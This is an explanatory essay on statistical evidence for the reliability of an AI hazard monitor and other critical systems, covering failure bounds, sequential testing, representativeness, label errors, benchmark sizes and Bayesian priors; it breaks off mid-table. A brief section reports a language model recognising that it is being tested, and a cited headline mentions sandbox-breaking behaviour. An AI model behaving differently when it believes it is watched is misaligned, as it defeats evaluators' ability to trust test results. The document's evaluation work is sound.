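The bound also holds only if the people scoring the test notice every failure. If they overlook half of the monitor's misses, a clean record on 3,000 cases supports an upper bound of only about 2 in 1,000 on the true failure probability. Failures are most likely to be overlooked in operating records, which may not have been kept to support a safety claim.

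Ladkin and Littlewood describe a client who wants to run a SIL 3 function on an operating system with about 100 million failure-free hours in its logs, more than three times what their table requires at 95% confidence. But an operating system's behaviour can depend on everything that has happened since it started up, so a single trial is a whole run from start-up to shut-down. Hardly any run will repeat exactly, and nobody can show that future runs will follow the same distribution. In *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (2015), Ladkin notes that Annex D nevertheless describes the method as "particularly appropriate" for operating systems.

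The hazard monitor is a better candidate, at least if it assesses each hazard without using information from earlier ones. It responds to separate demands, and the developer can reset it between them.

Daniels and Tudor reject the approach for most software. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it will run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020. By the rule of three, those hours would have supported a claim of less than one failure in about 11,700 hours. That record is misleading because it contained no 29 February, so the example doesn't show that the bound fails when the test represents real use.

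### Extending a test and retesting after a repair

These calculations assume that the assessor fixed the size of the test in advance. In case B, one miss in 3,000 hazards fails but one miss in 4,742 passes, so the developer has a reason to extend the test by staging another 1,742 hazards and hoping for no more misses.

A monitor just over the limit has a 5% chance of missing none of the first 3,000 hazards, and a 2.6% chance of missing exactly one of them and none of the next 1,742. If the developer can extend the test after one miss, the monitor's chance of approval therefore rises from 5% to 7.6%. If the developer can keep extending the test as long as the monitor has no more than five misses, the chance is about 13%. Each calculation of the bound is correct for a test of fixed size, but here the developer chooses the size after seeing results.

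*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) uses a confidence sequence to avoid this. An ordinary 95% interval has a guarantee for one sample size, chosen beforehand. A confidence sequence gives an interval for every sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. Statisticians call such methods anytime-valid because the guarantee holds even if the tester stops at any moment, for any reason.

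A simple test for the hazard monitor works on the same principle. The assessor keeps a running score, which starts at 1:

$$S = \left(\frac{1-0.0002}{1-0.001}\right)^{\text{detections}} \times \left(\frac{0.0002}{0.001}\right)^{\text{misses}}$$

Each detection raises the score by about 0.08%, and each miss cuts it to a fifth. The figure 0.0002 is a guess at the monitor's true failure probability, fixed before the test. A poor guess makes the test longer but doesn't invalidate it. If the monitor's failure probability is 1 in 1,000 or higher, the score does not grow on average, and by Ville's inequality its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The assessor can therefore check the score after every hazard and approve the monitor as soon as the score reaches 20.

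Being free to check the results during the test means that more testing is needed. A monitor with no misses reaches a score of 20 after 3,743 hazards, instead of 2,995 under the fixed-size rule, and one with a single miss does so after about 5,755 instead of 4,742. After 3,000 hazards the score would be only 11 in case A and 2.2 in case B, so the monitor would not yet have passed in either case. But the developer could carry on testing, which the fixed-size rule forbids. The assessor has to choose between the two rules before the test, because picking whichever gives the better answer afterwards would bring back the original problem.

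An anytime-valid bound describes one unchanging system, so it doesn't help after a repair. Once the developer has altered the monitor, the 2,999 detections in case B belong to a different system, and the tester has to start again. If nobody changes the software, the Clopper-Pearson bound can take a failure into account, so Daniels and Tudor are too strict when they write that a failure forces the tester to start again.

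*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why the record must be discarded even when the developer has only removed a fault. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. According to the paper, the only way to become confident that a repair did no harm is to run the software for a long time without a failure. The case for starting again is stronger for an AI monitor, because the usual repair is to retrain the model, which can change its response to hazards that it used to detect.

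Repeated attempts raise the chance of a wrong approval even if every test starts afresh. If each repair leaves the monitor just over the limit, it has a 5% chance of passing each new test and a 40% chance of passing at least one in ten. A certifier who sees only the tenth test would have no reason to doubt it. The certifier therefore needs to know about every attempt, and can require more confidence from later ones. For example, requiring 99.5% confidence in each of ten tests keeps the overall chance of a wrong approval to 5%, but each clean test then needs about 5,300 hazards.

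### Where testing runs out

Cutting the permitted failure probability tenfold requires ten times as much testing. A developer may be able to stage 3,000 hazards, but far stricter targets, which require many more, are common.

The test suites that AI companies use to check whether language models produce harmful output are smaller than that. The largest of the eight that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520. If a model produces no harmful output on AdvBench, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful output is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of getting this result. The same result on the largest suite gives a bound of 0.14%.

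Kaur does not dismiss such tests. A clean result on 299 prompts is enough to rule out a harm rate of 1%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many prompts. But the same clean result is almost no evidence against a harm that occurs once in 10,000 prompts, since a model with that rate would get a clean result on AdvBench 95% of the time. These figures assume that the prompts are independent, and they do not measure how the model responds to the different prompts it gets in real use.

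Kaur also found that published results often leave out what a reader needs to calculate a bound. The documentation for Anthropic's Claude 2 reports that the model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, from which the Clopper-Pearson method gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt and reported only how many prompts led to a harmful one. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

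Safety is even harder to demonstrate for self-driving cars, because fatal crashes are rare even with human drivers. Daniels and Tudor cite a 2016 analysis by Kalra and Paddock of how much driving a statistically significant result requires. If human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles, then by the rule of three a self-driving car must cover about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. If one death occurs, the requirement rises to about 474 million miles. A fleet that drove 100 million miles a year could cover 300 million in three years, but the driving software would have to stay the same throughout, so developers who update it every few months would never finish. They can make claims about less serious crashes much sooner, since those are more common.

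The rule of three requires three billion failure-free hours to show that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. That is about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this limit would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the limit is less extreme than it may look. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each of which adds to the risk.

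*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once every 10 billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure.

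Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could do better by recording how reliability improves as they remove faults and extrapolating the trend. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But the last few faults would cause failures so rarely that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

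Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a military-style command and control system. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the system's estimated average time between failures. By the 130th failure, the ratio was 70. Frequent faults show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less.

These results depend on how often the system has to act. Butler and Finelli found that a system that handles one input a day would need only about 16 months of testing to meet the same target, if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. Flight control software handles ten or more inputs every second, so testing it at that rate would be no faster than real use. The hazard monitor faces perhaps one hazard a year, so simulation could supply thousands of years' worth of demands in an afternoon, provided the simulated hazards are close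 enough to real ones.

Proof can also replace some testing. Ray and Thakkar's software uses logical reasoning to show that a program behaves correctly over as much of its input range as possible, then tests only the remaining inputs. If those make up one in a million of the inputs in real use, 3,000 test runs on them without a failure are enough to support a failure probability of at most one in a billion. Ordinary testing would need three billion runs. The software handles only programs that do fairly simple arithmetic on whole numbers, so it could not analyse a neural network that detects people in camera images.

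## What must be true of the test for its statistics to hold?

In case A, the monitor detected all 3,000 hazards, which gave an upper bound on its miss rate of 0.998 in 1,000. The bound holds only if the hazards were independent draws from the operational distribution, the labels were right, and the monitor in use is the one the developer tested. An ordinary Bayesian calculation relies on the same assumptions because it uses the same count of hazards and misses. Any of these assumptions can fail for an AI system, and it is rarely possible to tell from the count alone.

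### Matching the test to real use

A developer needs a description of real use to draw a representative test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* sets out a way to build one, using driverless trains as an example. The modeller lists what a train may meet, such as signals, weather and vehicles on a crossing, and divides each into classes, such as weak or strong wind. Each combination of classes is a type of situation with its own probability, and the tester draws test cases at random according to these probabilities.

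There are too many combinations to assign each probability by hand, so the modeller states only how common each class is and gives some rules for how classes depend on one another (for example, skiers are unlikely in hot, dry regions). An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations. An assessor can check the modeller's inputs against records, such as weather statistics.

Ideally, the modeller keeps dividing classes until the system is equally likely to fail on any situation within a class. According to the paper, this can hardly be done systematically. If "night" covers both floodlit and unlit yards, and the hazard monitor performs poorly only in unlit ones, a test with the right share of night hazards can still be unrepresentative.

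When a test has the wrong mix, the assessor can reweight its results. Suppose that 2,700 of the 3,000 hazards occurred by day and 300 at night, but that half the hazards at the customer's site occur at night. The failure probability in use is then

$$p = 0.5\,p_{\text{day}} + 0.5\,p_{\text{night}}$$

In case A the measured miss rate is zero whatever the weights, but the bound changes. A monitor that missed no hazards by day and 9.9 in 1,000 at night would have a 5% chance of detecting all 300 night hazards in the test. At the customer's site it would miss half that share, or about 5 in 1,000. Any monitor with a higher miss rate at that site would have less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a miss. The new upper bound is therefore about 5 in 1,000, which is five times the limit, so the monitor does not pass.

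In case B, if the single miss happened at night, the measured night rate is 1 in 300. Reweighting raises the overall measured rate from 0.33 to 1.67 in 1,000, so even the measured rate is above the limit.

A much smaller mismatch would also change the verdict. Case A passed with only five hazards to spare, so it would fail if night hazards made up 11% of real use instead of the 10% in the test. Reweighting makes a few night results count for much more, which is why *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* warns that it changes the significance of a result. Collecting more night results would fix this. With another 1,197 night hazards and still no misses, the monitor would pass for a site where half the hazards occur at night. Reweighting cannot help with a condition that the test left out.

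A certifier who doesn't trust the estimated mix of conditions can apply the limit to each condition separately. As *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* points out, a system that meets a limit in every condition meets it under any mix of them, as long as the demands within each condition resemble those in real use. The monitor would have to detect 2,995 hazards without a miss by day and another 2,995 at night. This doubles the length of the test, but the customer could then add night shifts without invalidating it.

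Separate limits also protect groups whose higher risk an average would hide. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes a hypothetical system that must miss at most 1 in 100 million people on a railway track. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million with dark skin. If both groups are equally common, the average is roughly at the limit, even though the system misses people with dark skin twice as often as the limit allows.

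It is harder to check whether a finished dataset is representative. MLEAP, a two-year project commissioned by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), studied this and other obstacles to approving machine learning. The *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) identifies more than 15 factors that affect whether data are complete and representative. The team tried existing tools on small datasets and then on aviation tasks, such as finding damage on aircraft. No tool could isolate even a few of the factors, and all the tools needed rigorous expert analysis, but the team still found them useful for structuring an assessment.

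EASA's (2024) conference slides on the project call the balance between representativeness and diversity delicate. If 1 hazard in 500 occurs in fog, a representative test of 3,000 hazards contains about six in fog. Even if the monitor detects all six, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate in fog is 39%. The developer can stage extra foggy hazards, and the assessor can then give them less weight in the overall figure, provided someone knows how common fog is.

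### When demands are not independent

Suppose the 3,000 hazards come from 300 recordings, with ten hazards in each. Hazards in the same recording share the lighting, the background and often the same person, so a monitor that detects one will probably detect the next. Statisticians estimate how many independent hazards the test is worth with the formula for effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

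Here n is the number of hazards, m is the number per recording, and ρ is the correlation between results within a recording. This correlation is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the monitor always detects all ten hazards in a recording or misses all ten.

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% upper bound with no misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 1.0 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,579 | 1.9 in 1,000 |
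| 0.5 | 545 | 5.5 in 1,000 |
| 1 | 300 | 9.9 in 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.1 nearly halves the evidence, and almost any correlation makes case A fail. The bounds are approximate because the formula describes the variance of an average, which is not quite the quantity needed to bound rare failures.

A bigger difficulty is that the assessor cannot estimate ρ from case A, because a test with no misses cannot show whether misses would come in groups. The assessor could borrow a value from an earlier version of the monitor that missed more hazards, or put a prior on ρ in a Bayesian analysis. The cautious alternative is to count each recording as one unit, so that the developer needs 2,995 independent recordings.

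*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* shows how much it matters whether one counts frames or scenes as separate tests. It examines car detectors that use laser scans and reject any detection whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The paper set thresholds in one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether they kept the share of wrong detections within a limit in another, such as rain. One of its two datasets, nuScenes, has 6,019 frames, but they come from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. Consecutive frames are half a second apart and show the same objects from nearly the same position.

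When the paper counted each frame as independent, 168 of 240 comparisons gave a definite answer, but only five did when it counted each recorded sequence as one unit. All five used a loose 10% limit that the paper included only for exploration. At its 1% limit, a developer needs at least 299 independent units to choose a threshold and another 368 to test it, so 150 scenes were too few.

Counting sequences can understate the evidence because it ignores any extra information in the later frames. It can also overstate the evidence, since several nuScenes scenes may come from one drive, with the same vehicle, day and weather. The paper recommends counting sequences unless the developer can show that frames are independent. The developer should also keep all frames from one recording together in either the training data or the test data, or the test will include near-copies of training images.

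Language model benchmarks have the same problem when several questions concern one passage of text. A model that misreads the passage may get all the questions wrong, so the evaluator should treat the passage as the unit of analysis.

### Which accuracy a benchmark measures

Evaluators can also ask a model the same question many times. Whether that helps depends on which of NIST's two accuracies they want to know: benchmark accuracy, for the fixed set of questions, or generalized accuracy, for the wider set of similar ones. With J questions and K attempts at each, the variances of the two estimates are

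$$\text{benchmark: } \frac{\sigma_w^2}{JK}, \qquad \text{generalized: } \frac{\sigma_b^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{JK}$$

where σ_w² measures how much the model's answers to the same question vary, and σ_b² measures how much its accuracy varies from question to question.

For example, a model might always answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and always get the other 20 wrong. Its accuracy on those 100 questions is 80%, with no uncertainty. But if the questions are a random sample from a wider set, a 95% interval for its accuracy on that set runs from about 72% to 88%. Asking each question 1,000 times would not narrow the interval, because the model's score on each question never varies (σ_w² is zero). Similarly, a developer who plays the 3,000 recorded hazards to the monitor ten times gets 30,000 results from a sample of only 3,000 hazards.

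Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the NIST publication that defines the two accuracies, tested 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. They compared ordinary averages with a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each language model and a difficulty for each question. In its simplest form, such a model gives the probability p_ij that language model i answers question j correctly as

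$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i - d_j$$

where a_i is the ability and d_j is the difficulty, which varies randomly from question to question.

The usual method divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, this method gave intervals that were too wide for benchmark accuracy. The same intervals were valid for generalized accuracy, but the mixed model gave similar estimates with narrower intervals.

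The mixed model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of the language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On word problems about tables of data, they were fairly consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than others. On logical arguments, they were less consistent on each question, and their accuracy varied less between questions. Extra attempts at the same questions would therefore improve the estimate more for the logic task, while improving the estimate for the table task requires new questions.

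The question writers' difficulty ratings for GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. A test balanced by what people find hard may therefore not be balanced for an AI system.

The mixed model is less useful for a safety claim about rare failures. Its narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, which evaluators can partly check against the pattern of right and wrong answers. Case A has no wrong answers, so evaluators have no pattern to check, and the results don't show which hazards are difficult.

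Even generalized accuracy can differ from accuracy in real use. *NIST benchmark reliability*, a response to NIST from Princeton scholars, draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 AI models. It calls its findings preliminary but consistent with a growing number of field reports that AI agents do not perform in deployment as their benchmark scores suggest.

### Wrong labels

A test compares the system's output with labels that are supposed to be correct. If 1 in 1,000 labelled hazards is not really a hazard, a monitor that is always right will appear to miss about three in a test of 3,000, and it has only a 5% chance of appearing to miss none.

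Developers have an incentive to find such mistakes, because correcting them improves the score. But if they recheck only the apparent misses, their corrections can only reduce the number of misses. They should also have people who cannot see the monitor's output recheck a random sample of the apparent successes.

Hazards that nobody labelled distort the results more, because they never enter the test. Suppose annotators overlook 1 hazard in 100 in the video, and the monitor misses half of those. The monitor then misses at least 5 in 1,000 hazards, even if it detects every hazard in the test. People and monitors may well overlook the same things, such as someone in dark clothes against a dark floor.

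A separate sensor, such as a pressure mat, can detect hazards that the annotators overlooked. But even if the mat registers 300 hazards and the annotators marked them all, the 95% upper bound on the share of hazards the annotators overlook is about 1%, which is too high for a target of 1 in 1,000. Staging hazards largely avoids the problem because the developer knows when each one happened, though staged hazards may be less realistic.

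In the laser study, a detection counted as wrong if it did not match a car that annotators had marked. At one threshold on the other dataset, KITTI, the detector accepted 1,536 "wrong" detections that had little or no overlap with any marked car. Some of these may have been real cars that the annotators had left out, but the study did not measure how many. To test the effect of another labelling problem, it put back 2,454 detections it had excluded because they were on vans or in unlabelled regions, and none of its stable results changed.

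### Changes after the test

An update to the model can invalidate a test result, just as a repair can. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier can change it at a time the developer did not choose. Replacing the camera or compressing the model to run on a cheaper chip can also change which hazards the monitor detects. A certifier can record a digital fingerprint of the model file and require the machine to check it at every start, but this check would not detect a replaced camera.

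After an update, the developer can easily test the new version on the same 3,000 recordings. The test is fair only if the recordings had no influence on the update. If the developer trained the model on them, or tried several versions and kept the one that scored best, a clean result is much weaker evidence.

One safeguard is to keep the test data from developers. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that tests AI models on datasets their developers cannot access. This keeps test questions out of the training data. Developers who submit many versions could still learn from the scores, so a certifier should also limit the number of attempts.

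The monitor can also stay the same while its surroundings change. In the laser study, a threshold set in clear weather let through about 9% wrong detections per frame in clear weather and about 17% in rain. A common measure of how well the uncertainty score separates right detections from wrong ones did not get worse, so an assessor relying on that measure would have missed the change. The rain results come from only 24 scenes, which also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not have been the cause.

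A March 2026 NIST report on the challenges of monitoring AI systems after deployment describes a growing need for such monitoring in addition to testing beforehand. For the hazard monitor, counting misses at a single site would be far too slow. If its miss rate rose to 1 in 100, the first miss at a site with one hazard a year would take 100 years on average. An operator with 1,000 such machines would see about ten misses a year, if somebody reported them.

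Operators can instead track the conditions, such as the share of hazards that occur at night, and ask for a new assessment when these move outside the tested range. This detects changes only in the conditions they measure.

### Systems that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that this Anthropic model was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company has offered little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

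Without that estimate, an assessor cannot correct the test result. Testers can make recognition less likely by using recorded demands from real use, or by running the model, without letting it act, alongside the existing system. An image classifier in a hazard monitor is unlikely to recognise a test in this sense, but it may respond to incidental features of staged hazards, such as the same actor appearing in all of them.

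### Why a larger test does not remove bias

Suppose a monitor misses 0.5 in 1,000 of the hazards in the developer's tests but 1.5 in 1,000 in real use, perhaps because the tests include too few night hazards. The limit is 1 in 1,000, so the monitor should fail. The table shows what happens as the developer stages more hazards of the same kind.

| Hazards tested | Typical number of misses | 95% upper bound | Chance of passing |
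|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 1.58 in 1,000 | 22% |
| 30,000 | 15 | 0.77 in 1,000 | 92% |
| 300,000 | 150 | 0.57 in 1,000 | over 99.9% |

More testing makes the wrong verdict almost certain, because the bound gets closer to 0.5 in 1,000, which is correct for the hazards in the test but not for the customer's site. A Bayesian posterior would also settle around 0.5 in 1,000, unless the prior ruled that value out or the analysis allowed for the difference between the test and real use.

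Evaluators of language models have begun to report confidence intervals, but *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) notes that this work mainly addresses the uncertainty from a limited sample. The paper describes high benchmark accuracy as, at best, a weak proxy for capability.

An assessor can allow for bias by writing the failure probability in use as the failure probability in the test plus a difference b. With 300,000 hazards and a bound of 0.57 in 1,000, the monitor meets its target if b is at most 0.43 in 1,000. In this example b is 1 in 1,000, but nobody could learn that from the 300,000 results. The assessor has to judge how large b might be from how the developer chose the hazards, how the monitor performs in conditions that seem likely to cause trouble, and what happens in early supervised use. Any remaining doubt belongs in the safety case, where the assessor can assign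 it a separate probability.

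## What does a Bayesian credible interval add, and what does the prior do?

A Bayesian calculation can give the probability that a particular monitor meets its target, but it needs a prior as well as the test results. When a test contains few or no misses, the choice of prior can determine whether the monitor passes.

### From prior to posterior

The assessor takes each possible failure probability and multiplies its prior probability by the chance of getting the test result if that value were true. For example, a monitor that misses 1 in 10,000 hazards has a 74% chance of detecting all 3,000 in the test, while one that misses 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance. A test with no misses therefore makes the first value about 15 times more probable relative to the second than it was before.

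To do this for every value at once, assessors often describe the prior with a beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, and its density at a failure probability p is proportional to

$$p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}$$

The chance of k misses in n hazards is proportional to p^k (1 − p)^(n−k). Multiplying the two gives

$$p^{a+k-1}(1-p)^{b+n-k-1}$$

The posterior is another beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + n − k. In this Beta-binomial model, the assessor only has to add the misses to a and the detections to b. The prior therefore works like the results of an earlier test.

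The share of the posterior at or below 0.001 is the probability that the monitor meets its target, and the posterior mean is the chance that it misses the next hazard:

$$P(\text{next hazard missed}) = \frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

*Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) introduced formulas for software that passes every test. The formulas combine the results of random testing with prior assumptions about the failure probability.

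### Three priors for the hazard monitor

The uniform prior, with a = b = 1, treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = ½, puts more weight near 0 and 1. It comes from a rule that gives consistent answers whether the assessor works with the failure probability or a transformation of it, such as its logarithm. People often call both priors "non-informative" because they include no knowledge of the particular system.

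The third prior is informative. Suppose the previous version of the monitor detected all 10,000 hazards in an earlier test. The developer has since retrained the model, so the assessor counts each old result as a fifth of a new one. Adding 2,000 detections to the uniform prior gives a = 1 and b = 2,001. Before the new test, this prior gives an 86% probability that the monitor meets its target.

| Case | Prior | Probability that the target is met | 95% upper limit | Chance of missing the next hazard |
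|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (no misses) | Uniform | 95.0% | 0.998 in 1,000 | 1 in 3,002 |
| A | Jeffreys | 98.6% | 0.64 in 1,000 | 1 in 6,002 |
| A | Previous version | 99.3% | 0.60 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,002 |
| B (one miss) | Uniform | 80.1% | 1.58 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,501 |
| B | Jeffreys | 88.9% | 1.30 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,001 |
| B | Previous version | 96.0% | 0.95 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,501 |

At 95% confidence, the monitor passes in case A with each of the three priors. In case B it passes only with the prior from the previous version.

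The uniform prior gives almost the same limits as the frequentist method. The beta distribution for the Clopper-Pearson bound has parameters k + 1 and n − k, while the uniform prior gives k + 1 and n − k + 1, a difference of one detection. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, show that among common non-informative priors, only the uniform prior and one named after Arnold Zellner agree with the rule of three. An assessor who misreads the frequentist 95% in case A as a probability is therefore in effect assuming a uniform prior.

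### What the posterior adds

An assessor can directly use the probability that the target is met to weigh the harm of a wrong approval against the harm of a wrong rejection. With the uniform prior, the 80.1% probability in case B would justify approval only if a wrong approval were at most about four times as bad as a wrong rejection.

The posterior also predicts future results. With the uniform prior, a monitor that has detected all of 3,000 hazards has only a 50% chance of detecting all of the next 3,000. The Jeffreys prior raises this to about 71%. Tuyl and colleagues correct the belief that the rule of three makes 3 a reasonable upper limit on the number of failures in a future test. Under the uniform prior, the chance of 4 or more misses in a second test of 3,000 is about 6%, so a 95% limit would have to be 4.

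A certifier should ask which kind of credible interval a developer is reporting. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) explains that an equal-tailed interval leaves out the same probability at each end, while a highest-density interval is the shortest one that holds the required probability. In case A with the uniform prior, the upper end of the 95% interval is 1.23 in 1,000 if it is equal-tailed, which is above the limit, and 0.998 in 1,000 if it is highest-density, which is below it. It is safer to ask for the probability that the target is met, which is 95.0% whichever interval is reported.

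### When the prior decides

In case A the monitor missed no hazards, so the a in the formula for the next hazard comes entirely from the prior, and halving a from 1 to ½ halves the predicted chance of a miss. If the monitor had instead missed 30 hazards in 60,000, the uniform, Jeffreys and previous-version priors would predict 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 misses in 1,000, so the choice of prior would hardly matter. The number of misses matters more here than the size of the test, because even after a very long test without a miss, the uniform prior predicts twice the chance of a miss that the Jeffreys prior does.

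The Jeffreys prior is supposed to contain almost no information, yet in case A it predicts fewer misses than the prior built on 10,000 clean results. Before the test, it gives the monitor only a 2% chance of meeting its target. But a clean test rules out nearly all the high failure probabilities, so the prediction then depends on how the prior spreads its weight among the low ones. Half of the weight that the Jeffreys prior puts below 1 in 1,000 lies below 0.25 in 1,000, compared with 0.5 in 1,000 for the uniform prior.

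An assessor who used the Jeffreys prior could approve the monitor after 1,920 hazards without a miss, instead of the 2,995 that the frequentist method requires. A monitor whose true miss rate is exactly at the limit would pass this shorter test about 15% of the time.

Smaller values of a and b can affect the result strongly, even though they correspond to an earlier test with hardly any results. With a = b = 0.01, four detected hazards would be enough to give a 95% probability that the monitor misses at most 1 in 1,000. This prior puts nearly all its weight on monitors that miss almost every hazard or almost none, and the first detection practically rules out those that miss almost every hazard.

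*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* concludes that non-informative priors can give conflicting advice when a test contains no failures, and warns that choosing one to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. Suppose the monitor in case A would replace an older device known to miss 1 hazard in 5,000. With a uniform prior, the predicted miss rate for the new monitor is 1 in 3,002, so the certifier would keep the old device, even if the new monitor's design gives good reason to expect far fewer misses. The paper recommends being "candid" rather than conservative, by putting all the available information into the prior. That is good advice for comparing two devices, but it depends on sound information, and a developer has an interest in presenting that information favourably.

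### Where an informative prior comes from

The record of an earlier version is the most direct source, but the assessor has to decide how much to discount it. In case B the monitor passes if each old result counts for at least 17.4% of a new one. The assumed weight of 20% is barely enough, and a weight of 10% would give only a 90.9% probability that the target is met. The developer could support a weight by showing how much the miss rate changed after previous rounds of retraining. Without such evidence, the verdict in case B depends on an unsupported choice of weight.

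A certifier could also base the prior on the results of similar monitors. If 90 of the last 100 met the target, that is evidence that the next one will too. But the count must include monitors that developers abandoned after poor tests, or the prior will be too favourable.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence in a self-driving car could also come from simulations, or from verifying a simple safety subsystem that can stop the vehicle without using machine learning. The assessor needs to discount simulated results too, because simulated hazards may be easier to detect than real ones. The assessor must also avoid counting evidence twice, for example by using the same recordings to build the prior and to test the monitor.

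Experts can also supply a prior, ideally through structured elicitation. Information from any source rarely determines a whole distribution, however. Zhao and colleagues point out that assessors often choose a mathematically convenient shape, which adds unjustified assumptions. The conclusion is very sensitive to those assumptions when there are few or no failures. They therefore developed a form of conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which takes a few justified beliefs and uses the worst prior that fits them.

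### When the prior and the data conflict

An assessor can check a prior before the test by calculating which results it predicts. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) recommends this prior predictive check to see whether a prior is reasonable. After the test, the assessor can compare the actual result with the same predictions.

Under the prior from the previous version, the probability of at least j misses in 3,000 hazards is about 0.6^j, so the probability of ten or more is about 0.6%. If the new version missed ten hazards, the most likely explanation would be that retraining had made the monitor worse, in which case the old record is no longer relevant. If the assessor still combined the prior with the new results, the predicted miss rate would be 2.2 in 1,000, compared with 3.3 in 1,000 in the new test, because the old results would lower the estimate.

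This check can easily fail to detect smaller changes. A new version that misses 1.5 in 1,000 hazards would typically miss four or five in the test. Under the prior, the probability of five or more misses is about 8%, so few assessors would treat that result as conflicting with the prior. Agreement between prior and data is therefore weak evidence that the old record still applies.

A prior can conflict with the test result without doing much harm. The uniform prior makes every number of misses from 0 to 3,000 equally likely, so it gives Case A's clean test a probability of only 1 in 3,001, which is a sharp conflict. The conflict matters little because the prior gives too much weight to unreliable monitors, and the test rules those out.

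### How the intervals perform in simulations

An interval's coverage is the share of repeated tests in which it contains the true value. Researchers can estimate it by simulating tests of a system whose true accuracy they know. A Bayesian 95% interval need not have 95% coverage. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* notes that this coverage is typically guaranteed only as the amount of data grows without limit. It also distinguishes coverage averaged over the prior from coverage at each possible true value. A certifier needs coverage at each possible value, because the monitor has a single, unknown failure probability.

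Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests of language models. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, generated 200 tests each with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for every accuracy, and repeated the experiment five times. The usual 95% interval, based on the normal curve, contained the true accuracy in only 92.5% of the 100-question tests, and less often in smaller tests.

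Two other methods, the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior and Wilson's interval, came close to 95% at every size. Wilson's interval, a frequentist method from 1927, also uses the normal curve but calculates the spread separately for each candidate accuracy, so it doesn't shrink to zero width when the model gets every question right.

The Bayesian interval was almost certain to do well in the main experiment, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval used as its prior. They therefore also drew accuracies from other distributions, such as one centred on about 83%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small tests, but this excess width shrank quickly as the tests grew. In further runs they fixed the accuracy at 50%, 80% or 95%. Even 95% accuracy means a failure probability of 5%, which is 50 times the hazard monitor's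 limit.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested more methods and reported their worst results as well as their averages. The paper introduces evalstats, a software package that chooses statistical methods for small AI evaluations. For right-or-wrong questions, Arawjo set 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98% and simulated 2,000 tests for each combination of pass rate and test size, with up to 100 questions per test. A second experiment drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the full benchmark score as the true score.

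| 95% interval | Average coverage, simulated | Worst coverage, simulated | Average coverage, real results |
|---|---|---|---|
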